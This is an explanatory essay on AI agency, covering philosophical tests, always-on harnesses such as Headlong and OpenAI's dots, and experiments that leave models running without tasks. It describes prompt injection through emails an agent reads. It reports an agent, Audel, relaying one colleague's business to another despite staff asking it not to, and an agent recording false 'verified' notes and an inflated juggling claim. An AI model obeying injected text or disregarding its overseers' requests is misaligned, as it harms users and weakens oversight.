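Butlin mentions InstructGPT but does not say whether it is an agent. The answer seems to depend on what counts as one output. If each token is an output, InstructGPT would qualify, with an episode one answer long, because each token changes the model's next input, the rating comes at the end of the answer, and training rewards early tokens for what they lead to. If the whole answer is one output, the model receives a prompt, replies, gets a score and then receives an unrelated prompt, which is much closer to the slot machines. Butlin's treatment of translation programs suggests the second reading, since he takes their outputs to be whole sentences.

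The difficulty disappears when developers use RL on tasks that take many rounds. A model looking for a fault in a program, for example, may run a test, read the result, change a line and run the test again, with a reward only at the end. Running the test brings no reward by itself, but the result helps the model find the fault. A model that learned from enough tasks like this would be an agent by Butlin's definition. He also holds that RL systems become agents gradually, as learning explains more of their behaviour, so a model trained mostly on text prediction, with a little RL, might be an agent only to a small extent.

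Whether a model is an agent depends on its training history, not on whether it runs continuously. A model with the right history would be an agent even if it answered one prompt a year. Waking GPT-3 every minute with a timer would not make it an agent, however long it ran, because the timer would not change how GPT-3 was trained.

### Tests drawn from living things

Barandiaran and Almendros reach a similar conclusion about language models for very different reasons. They apply three conditions for agency: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and others set out these conditions in 2009, using a swimming bacterium as the example.

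On individuality, they find it hard even to say what the system is. The candidates are the text passing through the network, the network itself, which transforms whatever it receives, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs. None of these produces or maintains itself, since people build the servers, pay for the electricity and save the weights.

On normativity, they argue that nothing is at stake for the model. The loss function that shaped it belongs to its developers, and no sequence of outputs puts the model at risk of falling apart. They cite as evidence that ChatGPT could often find a mistake in its own answer when asked to look, but did not notice it otherwise. This evidence is weaker now, as they partly acknowledge, because developers build such checking into their models. Their main point still holds, because a model that checks its work because training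 rewarded checking still loses nothing when the work is wrong.

Asymmetry is the requirement that a system be an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings. A prompt sets a language model going, and its computation then rolls downhill to the next token, but each token changes the text that determines the one after it. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that, with the right software around them, models can partly escape being purely reactive "by rewriting the landscape they roll through". They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs to act on. A model that writes itself a plan and later reads it has changed the conditions under which it will respond, which is close to what the bacterium had to do to meet the 2009 definition. On this view, running a model in a loop brings it closer to agency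 on asymmetry, but running it for longer makes no difference to the other two requirements.

"Transforming Agency" (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". Its training text is full of descriptions of people doing things for reasons, so its output has the structure of purposeful activity, and further training keeps that output within bounds that people find sensible. The paper concludes that ChatGPT carries out operations that would be actions if a person did them.

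Jaeger (2023) argues more strongly against artificial agents in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. An organism's first goal, he argues, is to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal. Its program is also inseparable from its hardware, since a cell's machinery for reading genes is itself a product of reading genes. A computer keeps the two as separate as possible so that one machine can run any program. Jaeger grants that an algorithm may choose among tasks without human intervention. But because a person supplied the tasks, the data and the computing environment, he concludes that "an algorithm's goals are ultimately always imposed from outside". In his view, even a task as general as completing sentences is one that people assigned to the language model.

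*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) argues that no one can list all the uses of an object in advance or deduce one use from another. An engine block, for example, can serve as a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. The paper holds that an organism finds new uses because it wants things, while an algorithm, which wants nothing, cannot tell which properties of the engine block are relevant and can only recombine what its designers put in. It extends this argument to mathematics, claiming that mathematical insight is not algorithmic.

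This has not held up as a prediction about performance. Language models readily suggest odd uses for engine blocks, and AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Roli and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They say that a program's results may surprise us and still follow from its starting conditions, and that people chose the measure of success it was trained on. This defence preserves their claim that algorithms don't want anything, but gives up their claim about what algorithms can't do. If an algorithm can discover whatever is needed to crack the coconut, not wanting anything no longer prevents it from doing so.

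They also say that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that no action therefore originates inside it. This is a fair description of one call to a model with fixed weights, apart from the random draw of each token. It fits less well when most of the input is text that the same model wrote earlier, because the history of the whole system then shapes what it does. Barandiaran and Almendros concede much the same point.

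Soto and Sonnenschein base their doubts about machine agency partly on the precariousness of life. They point out that an organism has to find food, avoid becoming food and make its own chemical components. These biologists and philosophers would want to see a machine that had to keep rebuilding itself, so a language model that ran all day would not impress them. Jaeger expects any artificial general intelligence to come out of a biological laboratory.

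### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that having a mind, or being an agent, depends on how a system's internal states relate its inputs to its outputs, not on what the system is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros state the view fairly before rejecting it. Someone reads that it will rain, knows that umbrellas keep off rain and takes an umbrella. A language model can draw the same inference from the forecast. It cannot pick up an umbrella, but it can message its owner to take one, and for a functionalist the reasoning is the same in both cases.

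Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives a reason to side with the functionalists. If agency required a particular material or origin, then an AI system that behaved and worked exactly as a person does would not be an agent, which he finds implausible. Roli and colleagues raise nearly the same objection to their own argument. They accept that it may be impossible to tell a very good imitation of agency from the real thing by observation, in which case their argument might have no practical importance. They reply that an account based on self-maintenance explains more about living things. That may be true, and it would be a good reason to use the account in biology, but it does little to help predict a machine's behavior.

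Functionalist accounts of agency differ on which function matters. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes the ability to model the results of one's own possible actions, and counts artificial systems that can do this as agents. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) requires that a system's goals and actions always reflect what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the range of things it can do, and its surroundings. A cat that has taken to pushing glasses off tables meets this condition, but a Mars rover does not, because people decide whether and how it explores.

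Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account requires neither life nor consciousness. They conclude that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents but might become part of one if engineers added memory and tools. They also say that a single-celled organism responds to light as its kind does, regardless of its individual history. The bacterium that Barandiaran and colleagues used as their standard example of an agent therefore lacks the kind of autonomy that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require.

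### Agency as a profile

Careful definitions may disagree about whether a bacterium is an agent because they require a yes or no answer. Dung proposes scoring a system separately on five dimensions. Goal-directedness means that the system's behaviour can be usefully explained as aiming at certain states and keeping to them when disturbed. Autonomy is the system's ability to start its own activity and, at higher levels, to rely more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without somebody carrying out its suggestions. Planning begins with Butlin's sensitivity to instrumental value and increases with how far ahead the system can plan. Intentionality, the most demanding dimension, means having beliefs and being able to reflect on them as reasons.

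The table follows Dung's examples where he gives them. The last two entries for the language model apply his criteria to a case he does not score.

| Dimension | Language model without tools | Game-playing RL agent | Bacterium | Human adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | At least minimal | Minimal | High |
| Autonomy | None | At least minimal | Minimal | High |
| Efficacy | None | Low, in a virtual world | Minimal | High |
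| Planning | None after text prediction alone | At least minimal | None | High |
| Intentionality | Unsettled | Conceivable for some | None | High |

Dung counts one system as more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so many pairs of systems cannot be ranked overall. Of his dimensions, autonomy is the one that depends on whether a system waits for prompts. Dung writes that ChatGPT "only starts acting once someone delivers a prompt to it", whereas a program that plays a video game keeps acting in its virtual world and an animal acts without being prompted. Giving a language model a timer and access to email would raise its scores for autonomy and efficacy without changing its weights or its scores for planning and intentionality.

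One of Dung's entries conflicts with *Simulators*. He attributes to text-predicting models the goal of predicting text accurately, because he thinks this is the best way to anticipate what they do. This works for ordinary outputs, but janus argued that it also leads people to expect a model to make its own text easier to predict, which the training gives no reason to expect. A minimal goal in Dung's sense therefore doesn't justify the inferences that Omohundro drew from goals.

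Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object to replacing the threshold for agency with degrees. They argue that people rely on machines but trust agents, and that whether to keep safeguards around a system depends on which of the two it is. They are right that somebody must decide about safeguards, but that person can do so without first settling whether the system is an agent. A developer deciding whether to let a program send email unsupervised needs to know how well it plans and what it tends to do, and a profile provides more of that information than classifying the program as an agent does.

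### When a model's words return to it

All these accounts describe a system as it stands. In April 2023, Kulveit and rosehadshar argued in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* that a predictor can become more like an agent because of what happens outside it. They drew on active inference, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors, either by changing its expectations or by acting to make the world match them. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat.

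A language model in training only does the first of these. Yet its outputs change the world, because people read them, publish them and act on them, and some of the resulting text ends up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and rosehadshar give the example of a model that finds an excellent way to explain a formula. Students learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blog posts. The next model trains on those, and training strengthens any computation inside it that produces the same explanation, because that computation now predicts the text better. The original model's outputs have made the world more like its own understanding of the formula, and this can happen without the model intending it.

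Suppose 10% of written explanations use a certain image, and a model learns to use it 10% of the time. If the model's outputs are simply added to the existing text, the share stays at 10%. But if people repeat that image twice as often as the alternatives, its share rises to 18% in the next round, then to 31% and 47%. Adding model outputs to the training text therefore doesn't raise the share unless readers also favour some outputs over others. They might have favoured the same explanation if a teacher had written it, but a model can put one explanation in front of millions of people at once, and its successor learns from the result.

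Kulveit and rosehadshar wrote that in 2023 the loop between a language model's actions and its perception of the results was open, or at least very slow, because months passed between a model's outputs and the next round of training. They expected developers to tighten the loop by releasing new versions, giving models live internet access and perhaps updating them continuously. More speculatively, they predicted that models would then become better at recognising their own effects on the world, and so more self-aware. Kulveit (2023) also argues in *Predictive Minds* that language models fit the theory except that they lack a tight loop of this kind.

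This challenges *Simulators*, whose argument assumes that outputs don't affect later inputs during training. That assumption is false over several generations of models. The loop does less to meet Butlin's definition, because the second model learns to predict the returned text just as it would if someone else had written it. The procedure doesn't compare what followed from one output with what would have followed from another, which is the comparison that led Q-learning to choose the key. Such a loop can select for outputs that spread well without teaching any model to spread them on purpose.

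Running a model without a break would also bring it no closer to closing the loop if it received no information about the results of its outputs. Tschantz, replying to the post, pointed out that in one sense the loop is already closed in an ordinary chat. The model reads and writes text, and its environment is whatever else writes to that text, such as the user. If the model makes a bad joke and the user complains, the complaint becomes part of the model's next input. With fixed weights, though, this feedback can change the model's behavior only for the rest of that conversation.

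## Always-on agents built from prompted models, 2023 to 2026

In spring 2023, programmers began writing software that fed a language model's output back to it, so that the model could work through many steps without a person prompting each one. The best known was AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published in March. A user gave it a name, a role and up to five goals. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, replied with a short plan and one command, such as a web search. AutoGPT ran the command, added the result to the prompt and called GPT-4 again. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, kept a to-do list. One call to the model carried out the first task, another wrote new tasks based on the result, and a third put the list in order.

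Both programs attracted much attention but finished little. They tended to repeat work they had already done, partly because the models of the time could read only a few thousand tokens at once and lost access to older results. Mistakes also stayed in the text and misled later steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never repairs an error, it completes 50 steps only about 8% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 95% of the time, so a loop that is nearly useless with one model can be practical with a more reliable one.

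Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, gives much the same reason for the return of such systems. Newer models are better at inferring what a user wants and at checking in at the right time. They are also cheaper, especially on long tasks. On one long coding benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5. On typical work the saving was 40%.

### Three ways to wake a model

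Most harnesses still run only when a message arrives. A coding assistant may call its model hundreds of times to finish one request, but then it does nothing until the next request.

Other harnesses also wake the model on a timer or when something happens. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people can run on their own computers, has a heartbeat that wakes the agent every 15 to 30 minutes to check for work, according to a guide from the website Future Humanism. Scheduled jobs handle recurring tasks such as a morning briefing, and text files with names like HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md hold instructions and notes. According to the guide, the heartbeat, scheduled jobs and files are the three configuration changes that turn a passive agent into a proactive one. All three leave the model itself unchanged. OpenLife, a later experiment, is built on OpenClaw.

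A harness can also call the model again as soon as the model finishes. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) introduced such a system, which the institute built with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released in August. The system's core is an endless loop that prompts a language model to choose its next thought given its past thoughts. The output may be reasoning, a script that the computer runs immediately, or both. Headlong adds the thought and any result to a running log, and software assembles the next prompt from that log. Headlong also logs messages from people, which it records as observations.

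The institute's Headlong agent, Audel, talks with many staff members over Slack, Telegram and a mobile app, but it has no separate conversation for each. Everything it reads and writes forms a single stream, so it often tells one person what it has been doing with another, although the staff have asked it not to. Audel once reviewed two colleagues' unfinished code without being asked and found a model name that should not have been written directly into the program. On its first day it sent someone a list of that person's eight neglected branches (parallel versions of a project's code), then wrote again ten minutes later to correct the count.

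The Laude Institute's diagram of the Headlong loop shows a series of separate runs, although the institute describes a Headlong agent as never asleep. Each run ends when the model produces no further script or marks its work as final, and the run then schedules the next wake-up. Headlong's continuity therefore comes from closely spaced wake-ups, at least at the level of the model.

### What the harness has to supply

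Anthropic's guide says that an always-on agent "is not actually 'always on.'" The phrase describes what the user experiences. The agent is asleep most of the time and wakes periodically for what the guide calls a run, in which it receives an event, does the task, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. A run takes place in a session, which is the transcript of messages and tool calls. During a run, the model goes through the same loop as in any other agent. The guide attributes the difference to five components around that loop: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

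The event inbox handles events that arrive together, a problem a chatbot rarely faces because its user normally sends one message and waits. An always-on agent may receive a customer's email, a server alert and a scheduled reminder in the same second. If each source called the model directly, the three events could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. Instead, every source writes its event to the inbox, a durable list that is usually a database table, and a background program takes events from the list and starts the runs. The list also records each event's status and can catch duplicates, so that an invoice that arrives twice need not be paid twice.

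A sleeping agent cannot keep track of time. Cloudflare says that when its servers remove an idle agent from memory, the losses include ordinary timers, variables and unfinished network requests. Saved data and saved schedules survive. The wake-up time therefore has to be stored on disk, and another program has to read it.

Memory carries information from one run to the next, but the model has to read it as text, and after a few weeks there is more than it can usefully read. Harnesses shorten old messages to make room, which can remove a detail that later matters. Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps the full log of a session outside the text that the model reads. The model can request any part of the log, continue from where it stopped reading, or go back to the events just before a particular moment.

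Permissions determine what the agent may do without asking. They matter more for an always-on agent than for a chatbot because the person responsible may be asleep when the agent is about to act. The outbox delivers finished work to the user, who is no longer watching a chat window.

*Autonomous agents that sleep*, by the programmer veelenga, divides the system even more sharply. An ordinary program called the controller, which contains no language model, runs all the time, keeps the records and receives events from the outside world. For each event, it calls the agent as a function, and the agent does one turn of work, reports a status and exits. The language model runs only during these short turns.

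### A day with a wake-up every half hour

Suppose a heartbeat wakes an agent every 30 minutes, and the agent works for two minutes each time. It would be active for 96 minutes a day, or about 7% of the time. It would probably still seem always on to its owner, who finds a briefing at breakfast and a warning about a cancelled train at five. An email that arrived at a random moment would wait 15 minutes on average for the next wake-up. With an event inbox, the email could wake the agent within seconds, and the agent would still sleep for most of the day.

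*Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day* (Baeke, 2026) describes a real set of personal assistants that run for even less time, a few minutes a day. Baeke built them on Microsoft's cloud service. Keeping a computer running for each one would have meant paying around the clock for a machine that sat idle 99% of the time. Starting a fresh computer for each request would have been cheap, but an assistant would have lost its installed tools and half-finished spreadsheets. He instead chose small virtual machines that he can suspend. The service saves the disk, or both the disk and the working memory, and later restores the machine as it was.

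If the interval in the illustrative day were two minutes instead of 30, each run would end just as the next began, and the agent would be active for all 1,440 minutes. It would cost about 15 times as much to run, and its behaviour might well change, since it would have 15 times as many occasions to do something. But if running without interruption made an AI a different kind of system, the owner could switch the agent from one kind to the other and back by editing one number in a settings file.

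### What dots do between conversations

OpenAI launched its own always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. Each has a cloud computer and a browser, runs on the model GPT-6 Astra and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Voorhees (2026) found in *OpenAI's Dots* that a dot can at first use only its own virtual computer, and that it asks for access to other things as tasks require them. By December, subscribers to OpenAI's cheaper Plus plan could also use dots.

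While its owner is away, a dot continues to work on goals the owner has set. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* gives examples such as updating a presentation as new data comes in, or writing and testing changes to an app. The dot also does what OpenAI calls proactive research, reading through the connected apps to look for ways to help. Dots can run scheduled checks between conversations too, according to *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026).

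Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a dot's proactive research uses tools that can look at an app's contents but not change them. This read-only limit does not cover a dot's other work, since a dot revising a presentation overnight, for example, has to be able to edit it. For such work, the owner can write custom rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, and can watch and redirect the dot in an activity view. Some jobs, such as changing a password, always stay with the owner.

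Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, repeats OpenAI's account of a tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. Nobody had asked it to look for missing invoices. The dot prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. The tester made his decision after the dot had found the problem and done most of the work, whereas with a chatbot he would have made it before. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes the same order of events for shopping. A dot sees that a television its owner recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request after the owner agrees.

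The approval step preserves much of what Holden Karnofsky wanted from a tool in 2012, since a person still chooses whether the plan goes ahead, but the person has less control over which plans come up. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) describes setting up a dot and entering nothing else. She began to receive notifications about things it had found, and they won her over after long scepticism about agents. This is one reporter's impression of a product at its best, but it shows that a dot can begin useful work without a specific request.

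Reynar, whose company sells a competing way to automate office work, points out a limit in what a dot pays attention to. In his example, a software supplier emails an office manager to say that a contract will renew a month early. The manager's dot may notice and tell the manager, but a colleague who planned to cut the number of licences before the old renewal date may never hear of it, because the dot works for the manager. An OpenAI dot can choose what to bring up, but only within the range set by its owner's goals and apps.

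### Is every observation a prompt?

All of this invites a deflationary argument. A language model computes only when it receives text, and that is as true of a dot at three in the morning as of a chatbot at noon. When the heartbeat fires, the harness sends the model a message. When Headlong feeds a thought back, it sends the model a message too. In each case the text for the next call is the old text plus two additions:

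cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + yₜ + uₜ

Here cₜ is the text the model reads at call t, yₜ is what it writes in reply, and uₜ is whatever else arrives before the next call. The plus signs mean joining text, and the harness may shorten the result. In a chat, a person writes uₜ. In an agent with a heartbeat, a clock triggers uₜ and a file supplies its text. In an agent that monitors Slack, uₜ may be a colleague's complaint about a bug, addressed to somebody else. In Headlong, uₜ is often little more than the next wake-up, and the model continues from its own yₜ.

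The argument extends to reinforcement learning (RL), because a policy also computes only when it receives an input. For a Pac-Man program, that input is the next screen from the game. On this view, an observation is a prompt that the environment supplies, and systems that wait differ from systems that run continuously only in who or what supplies the next input.

This seems right as a claim about mechanism. Anthropic's guide and Headlong's design both support it, since developers can build every kind of always-on agent described here from an unchanged model. It also rules out the idea that a timer gives a model inner activity it lacked.

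One could object that, by this argument, a blackbird also waits for prompts, since a worm is an observation for it. Franklin and Graesser's objection to counting every input as perception applies here too, because the word "prompt" distinguishes nothing if it covers every input. But a defender of the argument can drop the word and still maintain that these harnesses add no new way of computing. The comparison with the blackbird is less secure, because a brain stays active when it receives little sensory input, and its earlier activity drives much of what it does next. Of the systems here, only Headlong has anything similar.

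A better objection is that prompts and observations usually differ in content. A prompt typically contains a request. A frame of Pac-Man only shows the state of the game, such as where the ghosts are, so the purpose has to come from the policy. Heartbeats are closer to prompts, because the file the model reads at each heartbeat is often a list of instructions. The bug report in Slack is closer to an observation, because it describes a situation that a person or system still has to treat as a task.

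Language models make this distinction harder to maintain because requests and reports both reach them as text. An email that a dot reads during proactive research may contain the sentence "forward this thread to the following address". The model should treat that sentence as information about the email, but it may follow it because it was trained to follow instructions. Attackers exploit this weakness in what is called prompt injection. If an agent reads its owner's inbox, anyone who knows the owner's address can write part of its next input. Read-only tools limit what the agent can do while it reads, but the text can still influence later work if a note about it stays in memory.

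Authorship also matters for a practical reason that the formula leaves out. A person who types a prompt will probably read the answer, but the answer to a prompt sent by a timer may go unread.

### Testing the argument on Headlong

Headlong is the hardest case for the deflationary argument because people write so little of what the model reads. Suppose a Headlong agent produces one thought a minute and its team sends it 40 messages a day. People would write 40 of the 1,480 entries in that day's log, or less than 3%, compared with half the messages in an ordinary chat.

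Headlong also handles human messages differently from a chat, where whatever the model outputs next goes to the user as the reply. In Headlong a message joins the stream, and the model may answer it, come back to it later or leave it unanswered. One colleague asked Audel to pass a message to someone else. Audel declined, and when a follow-up arrived, the log recorded that it had read the message and chosen not to answer. The Laude Institute has not studied what happens when two people give conflicting instructions.

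If the team went on holiday, a chatbot would stop. An agent with a heartbeat would go through its checklist every half hour, with much the same result each time unless something in its apps changed. Headlong would keep producing thoughts, each depending on the ones before it. After a week, it might be thinking about something that had little to do with anything a person had written, or it might be repeating itself. The harness allows either, so the outcome depends on how models behave when they read mostly their own words.

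People still shape what the system does. They wrote the instruction to choose the next thought and the fixed instructions about how to use skills, and every call contains both. Without the standing instruction to choose the next thought, nothing would lead the model to treat the log as a train of thought. People also trained the model, and their training shows in Audel's projects. Reviewing code and tidying neglected branches are roughly what one would expect from a helpful assistant in a software team's chat.

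So Headlong fits the deflationary account of how the model computes. It fits less well with the suggestion that only the author of the next input has changed, because here the author is largely the model itself. When a clock or a colleague writes the input, the input explains what the agent does, but explaining why Audel audited someone's branches on its first day would require reading back through its earlier thoughts. Headlong therefore differs in what controls behaviour over time, and the difference comes from a loop that anyone can write in a few lines.

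### Which of the five properties they have

| System | Runs without interruption | Self-starting | Own goals | Learns while running | Control over its own thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness that acts only on messages | No | No | No | Only through saved text | Slight |
| OpenClaw with a heartbeat | No | Yes | No | Only through saved text | Slight |
| OpenAI's dots | Probably not | Yes | No, though they choose what to look into | Through memory and feedback | Slight |
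| Headlong | Nearly | Yes | In a weak sense | Through saved text and files | Some |

All the always-on designs can start work without a prompt, and this is the easiest property to add. OpenAI advertises that dots can work around the clock, but that could still mean sleeping between checks, the pattern Anthropic's guide describes. OpenAI also says a dot learns how its owner likes to work. Saved preferences could produce that effect without changing the weights.

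Headlong gets "some" in the last column because the model's output determines the next topic, whether to execute a script, and when a run ends. A Headlong agent can also inspect and edit the files that make up its harness, which gives it more control over its thinking than a chatbot has.

The entry for Headlong's goals is the most open to dispute. Nobody assigned Audel to audit the branches, so on this reference's definition the goal came from the system's own states and choices. Two copies of Headlong in different offices would probably take up different projects, like the RL agents that choose their own targets. By Barandiaran and colleagues' stricter 2009 standard, Audel has no goals of its own, because nothing in it breaks down if the branches stay neglected. It does need money to keep thinking, and the Laude Institute advises users to cap spending on the account that pays for the model.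 But the success of Audel's projects would affect that funding only if the people paying took an interest in the results.

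## Experiments that leave models running without a task, 2025 and 2026

Audel, the Headlong agent, took up its projects in an office with colleagues and unfinished code, so its log cannot show what a model does when nothing around it needs doing. Since 2025 several research groups have built harnesses that keep calling a model and give it memory and a few tools, but assign it no work. Some agents wrote philosophy, some invented sports, and many reread the same files until the run ended. How much we can learn about the models from this behavior depends on the few sentences the researchers gave them.

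### Ten cycles with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run lasted ten cycles, in which the model could reason, store and look up notes, and message a human operator, but could not run code. The operator replied but did not start conversations. As soon as the model finished a response, the harness called it again with the full history, and the finished response served as a private note for the next cycle.

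In the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before anything else, Szeider wrote, "You have no external task and can do what you want." He also called the model an autonomous agent "designed for continuous exploration" and added that nothing outside would trigger it, so it had to choose for itself what to explore.

He sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project and worked on it over several cycles. These were all the GPT-5 and o3 runs and one Grok run. One o3 agent chose to study ant colonies and came up with a "negative pheromone", a marker that steers ants away from a path. It turned the idea into an algorithm, wrote a test program it could not run, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code.

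In another seven runs, the agent turned to philosophical questions about its own nature. These were all three Opus runs, two of the Gemini runs, and one each from Grok and Sonnet. One Opus agent started from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and went on to theories of consciousness.

The agents in the remaining four runs experimented on themselves. One, a Gemini agent, asked whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that its first action in the ninth cycle would be to message the operator about predictability in complex systems. When the cycle began, it read its stored description of itself instead. The agent attributed this to a "strong internal pull" to consult its identity before acting. For the next test, it predicted only the category of its first action.

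The failed prediction is a little odd, because the model could see it and could have made it come true by following it. Evidently, a model need not follow a plan it wrote in the previous call. The agent's explanation is harder to rely on. *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026) describes a later experiment in which four models worked on an impossible task and rated its unpleasantness from 1 to 7 with every tool call. Some had a tool that supposedly cleared their internal buffers and restored their equilibrium. The tool only returned a sentence saying it had done this, but ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after the models used it. A tool described as a status check had little effect. The task was still impossible, so the ratings followed the wording in the context. The "pull" in the agent's explanation may similarly be a phrase that suited the situation rather than the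 cause of what the agent did.

Three of the six models each showed a single pattern across all their runs. If the pattern did not depend on the model, three or more models would do this at most about 3% of the time. But Szeider derived the patterns from the same runs that he then sorted into them. He also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software draws each token, at or near zero, so three runs from an identical prompt should resemble one another anyway. Grok, however, produced all three patterns at a temperature of zero.

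No agent asked for more capabilities, tried to continue beyond its session or complained about its limits. This is mildly reassuring at best, since agents with ten cycles and a notepad had little opportunity to cause trouble. Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training on human writing, and does not claim that the models are self-aware.

A much smaller model did much less without an assigned task. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) told Qwen3-4B to be curious and to propose its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for perfect and square numbers, all common exercises in training data. It looked through the files around it only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same ones. When it did not record that it had finished a task, it set itself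 the same task again in the next run.

### Thirty hours on an island

Szeider's agents had almost nothing to act on except their own notes. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT instead gave an agent a body on a simulated island with flat-topped hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent, which they named Eko, was Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. It read the position and shape of every object as text, and it could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. Thirteen copies ran separately for thirty hours each, from identical starting conditions.

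Every hour the harness restored the island and started a fresh conversation. Only the agent's folder carried over. It held a log of past events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any notes or programs the agent had written. Cloos and colleagues introduced the resets because agents left in one long session became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, even though the software summarised the conversation as it grew. Their thirty hours of activity are therefore thirty separate sessions of one hour each.

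The agents stacked towers, climbed hills and laid out patterns on the ground. One spent most of its fourth hour spelling its name in cubes. It later mounted the ring on a hill as a basketball hoop and set up cubes as bowling pins. It also managed to wear the ring by placing it where the body reappears after falling off the island, then stepping off the edge. Another agent made a ground figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, each time checking its list of earlier figures and choosing a shape not on it. Agents sometimes did nothing, and one replied to the harness's messages with single dots after building a spiral galaxy.

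One agent corrected its own mistaken claim that it could juggle. It had recorded that it could keep two blocks in the air and had built a monument to the achievement. It then tried for fifty rounds of throwing and catching, and its program reported complete success in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent noticed the contradiction and worked out that its program had been grabbing each block again before the block left its reach. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

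Cloos and colleagues argue that behaviour like this meets classical criteria for play. The agents made up rules, returned to old activities in new forms, treated objects as other things, and dropped or changed goals they had set themselves. The researchers leave open whether the agents enjoyed any of it. They also had a language model score runs with three Claude models on these four criteria, and Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each.

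Agents built on other companies' models did far less. Cloos and colleagues ran five agents on GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and five on Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time tidying their files and resting.

### Learning through notes

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four goals in turn, with an hour for each, and compared the results with those of thirteen agents new to the island. The Spire is the island's highest point.

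| Goal | Agents with 30 hours' experience | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar overall, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | Similar overall, and all reached more than 4 |

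The model's weights were the same in both groups, so the difference had to come from the memory files. To check this, Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files and ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each goal.

The twelve cubes on the island are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. One agent had discovered this and built six towers on average. Without its notes about the rock, it built two, while its results on the other goals did not change. Another agent had found that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher because it keeps the speed of the jump. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them by hand. Codex had added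 the rule that allows the jumping throw while writing the island's code, and Cloos and colleagues had not known about it.

Notes could also do harm. One agent had written that placing blocks by hand was unreliable and that towers had to be built by throwing. This was false, and deleting the note increased the height of the agent's tallest tower. Another agent had written that jumping was useless for climbing, marked the claim as "verified", and advised against wasting time trying. It never got onto a raised platform, although other agents repeatedly jumped onto them.

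Cloos and colleagues selected only three agents for the deletions, so the results do not show how common such effects are. They do show that text alone can carry a skill or a mistake from one session to the next. Eko therefore learned while running, although no reinforcement-learning reward for curiosity adjusted its weights. It also depended on its notes more than an animal depends on any single memory, because the model started each hour with no information about the island except what was in the files.

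### A budget that counts as a life

Agents on the island lost nothing by wasting time. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) drew on Ashby, autopoiesis and the 2009 conditions for agency to try to create agents whose activity would contribute to their own survival. Masumori and colleagues ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, using the OpenClaw harness with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Gemma models underneath. Every model call cost money from a budget, and they counted an agent as dead when the budget ran out.

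The heartbeat initially woke the first agent every five minutes, and the agent used most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its description file as a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". The agents later set their own heartbeat intervals. They published essays, ran websites and kept records of whom to trust, and one composed more than a thousand pieces of music.

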